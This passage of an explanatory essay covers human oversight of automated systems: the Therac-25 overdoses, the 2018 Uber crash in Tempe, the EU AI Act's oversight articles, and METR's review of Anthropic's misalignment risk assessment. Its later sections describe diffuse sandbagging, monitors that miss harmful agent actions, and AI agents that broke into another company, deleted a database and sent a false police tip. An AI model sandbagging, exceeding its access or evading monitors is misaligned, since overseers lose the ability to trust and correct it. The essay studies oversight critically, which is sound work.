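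Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, found the cause. He took the machine out of service at once and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After some practice, he could edit the prescription fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 whenever he wanted. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager explained that the edits had to be made quickly.

The Therac-25 accidents therefore offer some support for human checking, but more for human review than for human approval. The operator could not protect the patient when she had to press a key within seconds and her screen showed a false reading. A hospital physicist, who had time, knew the machine and had the authority to shut it down, worked out how it gave overdoses that its manufacturer had repeatedly called impossible, but only after two of the hospital's patients had received fatal ones.

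### The hardware that AECL put in

AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape the switch underneath so that nobody could use it for editing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. Without the key, operators could no longer make the correction that had set off the fault in Tyler, but the next accident had a different cause.

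In January 1987 an operator in Yakima was preparing a patient for X-rays. The turntable was in a position meant only for aiming, with a mirror in the beam's path. The software checked the turntable only if a counter was not at zero. The counter went up by one each time the program ran through its setup routine, but it could only hold numbers up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button just as the counter returned to zero, so the program skipped the check and turned on the beam. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

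A separate sensor that blocked the beam whenever the turntable was in the wrong position would very probably have prevented this. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent check of the position 16 months earlier, and the Canadian radiation regulator had asked AECL for one in November 1985. The regulator had also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end a treatment instead of pausing it. AECL had responded by reducing the number of times an operator could press P from five to three, but had not installed an independent interlock.

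After the second accident in Yakima, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. AECL's final plan, in July 1987, included:

- a sensor, separate from the old switches, that showed the turntable's position
- interlocks to keep the beam off when the turntable was in the wrong position
- a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software
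- a full suspension, with no P key, after any problem with the dose

Before these changes, the machine shut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took about 300 milliseconds, long enough to deliver a lethal dose. No person could have reacted fast enough, and a faster stop could save a life here, unlike in the case of the false invoice for chairs.

Another advantage of the single-pulse circuit over the taped key was that AECL did not have to know which fault would cause the next overdose, because the circuit limited the result. Leveson and Turner wrote that "there is always another software bug." Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that the agency couldn't be certain of having found every software problem, but was confident that the added protection would prevent another catastrophe.

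Sentry only partly resembles this circuit. It has its own chip, but it consists of software, some of it AI models, while the circuit compared a signal with a fixed threshold. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups companies still use. A separate chip does not protect Sentry from a programming mistake like the one in the Yakima counter.

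### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a road in Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

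| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an imminent collision and began a one-second delay before braking | Looked up at about this point |
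| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Lost control to the operator | Began to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles (63 km) an hour. The software had detected her early enough but never correctly predicted her path, because each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements. The engineers had also not designed it to predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, even though Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers and were trained to deal with them.

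Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the system waited while it checked whether the danger was real or the operator took over. It did not alert her when the delay began, and the car travelled about 60 feet (18 metres) in that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

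Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking that could recognise pedestrians. This braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the car's speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

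Volvo's simulation results may be too favourable, because the company was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably. In Volvo's simulation, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the time of impact in the real crash, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software had recognised the emergency. Much of the difference in outcome probably came from what Uber had designed its system to do next.

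Uber resolved the conflict between the two systems by changing its radars' frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

Volvo's safeguard was partly software. It was independent because a different company had designed it for a narrower job. Sentry and OpenShell have the same maker, so they lack some of that independence.

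### Two operators, then one

Unlike the operator in Tyler, the Uber operator could probably have prevented the death. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. In the last three minutes of the trip, she looked down 23 times.

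Uber required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, on a route she had already completed 73 times in automated mode. Bainbridge had thought people could watch for a rare failure for only about half an hour. The NTSB also reviewed research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Improving the driving software could therefore make the operator a worse safeguard.

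Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that this change gave the driver more to do and removed a person who might have seen the danger or reminded her to watch the road.

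A camera inside each Uber car also recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. That number should have suggested that the problem went beyond a few careless people. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos, and Uber had given her an award for her performance at the end of 2017. As with the OpenAI agents' written reasoning, the company had a record of the problem but did not check it.

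The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes, all resulting from an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced.

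When testing resumed, Uber put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor assigned to review the video. Uber was now automatically monitoring the driver as well as the road.

### Who took the blame

In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for Herzberg's death. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

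*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash and was written while the operator was still waiting to learn whether she would face charges. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe an operator who takes the blame despite having had limited control. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense. Elish adds that this can happen by accident as well as by design.

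Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators there shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to explanations that leave out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

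The Uber operator fits this idea only partly, because she had some control. She had a clear view, a brake pedal and a few seconds to react, and she broke a rule she had learned in training. Elish's concept is more useful for explaining why she was the only person convicted. Other people had decided to switch off Volvo's braking, delay Uber's own, remove the second operator and leave the videos unwatched. Each decision seems more distant from Herzberg's death than the operator's glance at a phone, but together they made that glance far more dangerous.

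The person with the least control does not always take the blame. The operator in Tyler had much less control, because her screen showed the correct prescription and a dose that was too low, yet Leveson and Turner report no criminal charge against her. The lawsuits they describe over the accidents were settled.

A company that uses AI agents could have both kinds of operator. An employee who must approve a payment without access to the delivery records is like the operator in Tyler, and closer attention would not help. One who has the records but approves hundreds of correct payments for every false one is more like the Uber operator. If that employee misses a false invoice while reading the news, the employee was careless, but the employer also chose how many payments to send to one person and whether to check that anyone was still reviewing them.

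### Doses, collisions and invoices

These accidents make a strong case for independent automatic protection, but the dangers they involved are unusually easy to define. Engineers can set a limit that no proper pulse of radiation will exceed, and a simple circuit can enforce it. No such limit can distinguish a false invoice for €4,200 from a genuine one. Stopping is also fairly safe in radiation therapy, because the patient can usually complete the treatment later.

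A collision is just as easy to define but harder to predict. Uber's software had to identify Herzberg and predict her path, and Uber delayed the brakes because it didn't fully trust the results. Needless braking is also risky. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say that sudden braking caused these collisions, but they help explain why engineers would hesitate to let the car brake hard for every suspected obstacle.

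An error in an office task is even harder to identify, because people may disagree about whether the result is wrong even after seeing it. Sentry can enforce a list of approved accounts much as the Therac-25's new circuit enforced a limit on the beam. Its AI models, which are used to detect suspicious changes in an agent's behaviour, are more like the Uber software used to identify Herzberg, and they will sometimes be wrong. A customer tired of false alarms may want to add a delay or switch the models off.

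A separate chip can keep an agent from disabling its own automatic protection, but it cannot stop the company that owns the chip from doing so. AECL and Uber were free to leave out protection that their machines later turned out to need. After the crash, Uber moved its operational safety and training staff into a department independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. It also gave every employee a way to request a halt to testing over a safety concern.

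## The European Union's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems, so the companies responsible for them have less freedom than AECL and Uber had.

The duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. Suppose a software firm builds an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and rejects the weakest, and a supermarket chain buys it. The software firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

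### What overseers must be able to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy, so an agent that rejects applicants by itself should need stronger measures than one that only sorts them.

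The provider must also supply the system in a form that gives overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples here do not come from the Act.

| Ability in Article 14 | What it could mean for the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | A recruiter notices that the agent has rejected every applicant from one college |
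| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter knows that people tend to accept a computer's ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can interview someone the agent turned down |
| Intervene, or stop the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state | The recruiter can halt the agent without losing the unread applications |

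The provider only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but a recruiter can be fully aware of it and still accept every ranking.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying people by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum work if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police may therefore be exempt, even though a wrong match can lead them to arrest the wrong person.

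Requiring the two people to check separately helps, but as with two AI monitors, the second check adds little if both see the same blurred photograph beside the same suggested face.

### A stop button and someone who may press it

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). Without that authority, a recruiter could do little with a stop button. The two articles therefore require both a technical means of stopping the system and a person able to use it.

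A watchdog chip could supply part of the technical means for human oversight. Sentry's automatic quarantine would not satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the article concerns what people can do. ServiceNow's kill switch comes closer to satisfying it because a person operates it. The overseers' competence matters as much as their authority, since OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the June alert and still advised against a stop.

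Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Logs kept for six months would have lasted long enough for Anthropic to find the false police tip, but perhaps not the January intrusion it discovered in August.

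Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. The supermarket chain could assign 2,000 rejections a day to a well-trained recruiter with full authority, who would soon develop approval fatigue. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. Such a chart may show who has the authority, but not whether that person has enough time to review the decisions.

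### Postponed until December 2027

Companies do not have to comply with either article yet. The duties for uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force six days before that date.

The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk. The duties for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and policing, apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

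The lawmakers said that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance unnecessarily expensive. This argument is reasonable when the duty is as vague as "effective" oversight, since companies can't easily comply before the standards are written. But the delay also means that companies will have used agents in hiring for years before anyone can enforce these articles.

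Some systems will stay exempt for longer. If the software firm sells its first hiring agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. Companies update agents often, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

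The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied to ordinary AI systems. Companies previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Which agents the rule covers

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions cover them and that the high-risk requirements apply only to agents classified as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within those areas, classification also depends on the agent's intended purpose and actual use. The IAPP contrasts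 a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness.

| Agent | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Employment is on the list |
| Assesses whether people can have a loan | Yes | It controls access to an essential service |
| Answers employees' general questions | No | It makes no decisions about them |
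| Pays a company's suppliers | No | Paying invoices is not on the list |
| Writes and tests ordinary business software | No | Programming is not on the list |
| Tries out forms on random websites | No | The test has no listed purpose |

Most of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 would therefore fall outside Article 14, including the one that deleted PocketOS's database and the one that wrote to the Philadelphia police. The classification depends more on what a system is used for than on how capable it is. A simple program that ranks CVs is high-risk, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company while taking a hacking test, which is not a listed use. A modern version of the Therac-25 would probably count as high-risk if AI performed its safety functions. Even then, the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit requirements such as Article 14 where product law already provides equal protection.

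The Act has separate rules for the AI models that agents are built on. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be factors in whether it is classified as posing systemic risk. If it is, its provider must manage risks including those from its use in agents. These duties do not apply to a business that lets an agent pay its bills. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

### Whether such rules make matters worse

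Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that such requirements can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, including the 2021 draft of the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green first objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, in ways that increased detention and racial disparities. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Green also cites some contrary evidence from Allegheny County,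 Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff managed to override many of their system's errors.

Green then argues that ineffective oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it. He argues that if the court distrusted the program, it should have kept the scores away from judges until someone improved it.

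A legal requirement for human oversight can also help to create a moral crumple zone by shifting blame for a system's failures onto the people who use it. After the Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that they could have investigated better, but holds the people who chose the system more responsible.

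Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm was. For the others, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how strong the evidence is that the algorithm is reliable. If the agency relied on human oversight, it would have to show by experiment that people could perform it and that it improved decisions. Green would test members of the public in a laboratory first, then the professionals who would do the job. Until there was evidence that the oversight worked, everyone should assume it was "likely to be ineffective". The agency would publish its report, wait for approval from the public or an elected body, and continue monitoring afterwards.

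For the hiring agent, this would mean showing that recruiters using the agent choose better than recruiters working alone. This demanding test would have exposed the weakness of permission prompts before companies relied on them. It would also be slow, so the company might replace the model before the trial finished.

Green's evidence also comes largely from predictions about people. A judge given a risk score cannot check whether the defendant will commit a crime next year, whereas someone reviewing an invoice can check whether the goods arrived. His pessimism is therefore more convincing where the overseer has nothing to check the machine's output against.

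### What 1,411 professionals did with biased advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran a large experiment on this question, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to build two kinds of AI adviser, a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality and a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

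In summer 2023 the researchers recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in the same two countries. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The experiment gave 474 of them the fair adviser, 477 the generic one and 460 no AI. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did many sums or repaid more of the loan.

The participants didn't follow the AI much. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that the rate was the same whether or not the AI was biased.

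The advice still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair adviser, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic adviser, they discriminated against women and Italians, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, which is similar to the awareness that Article 14 requires.

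The payment gave participants a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice, which makes this result harder to interpret. The generic adviser was more accurate on the available data (about 91%, against 85% for the fair one), and most participants would have earned significantly more by always following whichever adviser they had. But employers can create similar incentives. In interviews afterwards, participants saw themselves as representing their company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

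In an American experiment, people followed AI advice more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that 528 participants screened equally qualified men for 16 kinds of job. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI was moderately biased, they followed it, whichever group it favored. When it was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than its advice.

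Many professionals overrode the AI to suit their own preferences, which Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice. Article 14 mentions automation bias but not this opposite tendency. It gives overseers the power to override without specifying when they should, so a recruiter who learns to distrust the agent's ranking may return to an older prejudice.

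### How far the Act answers these objections

Article 14 is better than a bare instruction to keep a human in the loop because it addresses automation bias and regulates the design of the system as well as the people around it. If a system's only warning was "Malfunction 54" and the manual didn't explain it, the provider would have trouble showing that an overseer could interpret the output. The article also directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements, so a company can't use a human reviewer as an excuse for skipping those requirements. Both articles place their duties on companies, not on the recruiter at the screen, which answers part of Green's objection about blame, though they don't stop an employer from disciplining the recruiter.

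The law may still fail in the offices where people do the checking. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. The software firm can add a warning to its product, but the supermarket chain decides how many applications the recruiter must review in a morning. The paper also identifies difficulties in enforcing a duty to make people aware of the bias.

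*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess these requirements. An inspector can check for a stop button and read a training certificate, but would have to plant bad rankings to learn whether the recruiter notices them. Neither article requires such a trial or sets a share of errors that overseers must catch, a gap that Green's burden of proof would fill.

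*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, recommends some of what the AI Act lacks: clear rules on when to override, continuous monitoring of results, and feedback that shows decision makers their own performance and possible biases. The Omnibus includes Articles 14 and 26 among the subjects of the Commission's future guidelines. Those guidelines could turn "necessary support" into a limit on workload.

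### "Human control" in London, Beijing and Washington

Political leaders were using much broader language by late 2026. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law.

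Governments would still have to negotiate who does the overseeing, what that person must be able to stop, and whether to penalize a country that ignored the compact. Independent checks could matter more than the promise of control if the checkers can see a company's records and publish what they find.

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI that November, in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The phrase does not specify which humans should have control, or whether they must make each decision as it arises. When Sentry quarantines an agent without asking anyone, the agent is under human control only if writing the policy beforehand is enough.

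The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each shot, which would rule out automatic defence against incoming missiles. If it only means that an officer switched the system on, almost any weapon would meet the requirement.

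## METR's review of Anthropic: outside checks on a company's monitoring

Anthropic already lets outsiders check some of its safety claims, a small version of the independent checks that Burnham wants nations to agree on. On 20 October 2026 METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, published a review of Anthropic's assessment of the danger from its models. METR's best guess was that the danger had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. But METR attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and it thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

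### What Anthropic claimed

In August, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of models it had built up to 15 July. One section covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings", roughly the risk that a model with access to important systems pursues aims its developers did not intend and causes a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its previous rating was "very low", and Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support that rating.

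Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims, four of which appear here in simpler words. The right-hand column, which is not Anthropic's, suggests what an outsider would need in order to check each claim.

| Anthropic's claim | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly | Tests of those abilities, and a way to tell whether a model held back |
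| Severe misalignment that affects nearly everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely | Training records, and transcripts of real work as well as tests |
| If misalignment is known or appears only in some contexts, safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe | Monitoring logs, and permission to plant harmful actions |
| If a model has the severe, hidden kind, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe | The same, using a model that tries to avoid the monitors |

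Anthropic was much more confident that the worst case wouldn't arise than that its safeguards would work if it did. It also considered what it calls diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does slightly poor work across many tasks. A watchdog chip would have little to detect, because each error would occur in work the model was permitted to do and might be very small.

The assessment also includes a review by Claude, which is hard to count as an outside check.

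### What METR could see

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's assessment, so they judged its monitoring from the company's own description.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring. METR reports this in its review, but readers can't see the examples to judge whether METR overreacted.

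*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a similar difference between the public and private versions on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it added that exceeding two seemed plausible.

There are good reasons to withhold such material. A description of what a monitor misses could help an attacker or teach a future model how to avoid the monitor. But those reasons apply much more strongly to weaknesses than to strengths. If a company withholds the details of its failures and publishes its successes, its monitoring will look better to the public than it is, even if nobody intends to mislead.

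According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists a disclosed instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. In both cases Anthropic had monitoring in general, but it wasn't working where it was needed.

People also read very little of what the agents do, about 50 trajectories (full records of an agent's run) a week according to ai.rud.is. If they picked those at random, they would have about a 23% chance of finding a one-in-10,000 error within a year. Automated monitors presumably select many of the trajectories, which improves the odds.

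### A judgement that rests on limited abilities

Jurkovic and colleagues called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They still agreed with the rating because they thought the models were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, regardless of the models' aims or the quality of the safeguards.

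An invented example shows why that can be enough. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model tries to cause it, the model is able to cause it, and the safeguards fail. The chance of all three cannot be greater than the chance of any one of them. If an outsider can show that there is only a 1% chance that the model has the ability, the total risk is at most 1%, even if the outsider knows nothing about the model's aims or the safeguards.

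This limit can rise as models improve, even if nobody weakens a safeguard. If a better model has a 30% chance of having the ability, the outsider can no longer promise anything below 30%. Anthropic acknowledges this problem. The first limitation it lists is that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and a later one is that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

METR's review came out 97 days after the date the assessment covered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On the central estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress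 in those 97 days as it used to make in six months. The "low" judgement about July was therefore less reassuring by late October than the word suggests.

METR has been more critical of Anthropic since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where it also agreed with the company and could be suspected of looking for reasons to do so. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. It found faults in Anthropic's evidence, including a missing survey answer that Anthropic had counted as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the claim based only on the evidence Anthropic presented, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

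In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both reviews strongly suggest that METR was not just trying to please the company.

### Anthropic's side

Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to the October review. It commented before publication, and METR made minor changes to the wording and method but none to its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. It deserves some credit for that, since a company mainly concerned with its reputation would have been tempted to cut the phrase "far from adequate".

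Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, says the company wants to be publicly accountable. But it argues that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore proposes giving outside evaluators deep access and having them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, but Jurkovic and colleagues had started their review under the older terms and did not have that access.

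Later that month, Dario Amodei defended the company's wider record in a reply to another critic, Nathan Calvin, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays among the leaders, and that its sacrifices for safety far outweigh the items on Calvin's list. He cited its support for a California safety law and its strong biological safeguards. He also accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, and wrote that companies of Anthropic's size ought to face harsh criticism. These are reasons to believe in the company's intentions, but they don't show how many harmful actions its monitors miss, which was METR's concern.

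Working with METR has also helped Anthropic find problems, including the January intrusion. Anthropic's own staff found the intrusion because they had to put the records in order for METR.

### More access, less to publish

The November assessment of research speed shows what METR could do with more access, and what happened when it tried to publish.

| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Assessment of research speed, 5 November |
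|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal assessment | The internal assessment, company data and about 15 interviews |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

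METR's greater access meant that it saw more information it could not publish. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up its competitors. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This right is valuable because readers at least know how far they are relying on METR's word. METR thinks they have to rely on it more than would be ideal.

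Bot Mutiny reports two further limits. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six METR evaluators now inside Anthropic can publish without a veto, which is an improvement on the terms of the October review. However, as the November redactions show, the right to publish a conclusion does not necessarily include the right to publish the evidence for it.

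### Who the evaluators depend on

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

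METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it used free computing credit. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. Disclosure lets readers allow for bias but doesn't remove it. Few people understand these systems well enough to examine them, and many of them know each other or could work for the companies. Evaluators with no ties might miss what METR noticed in the withheld examples.

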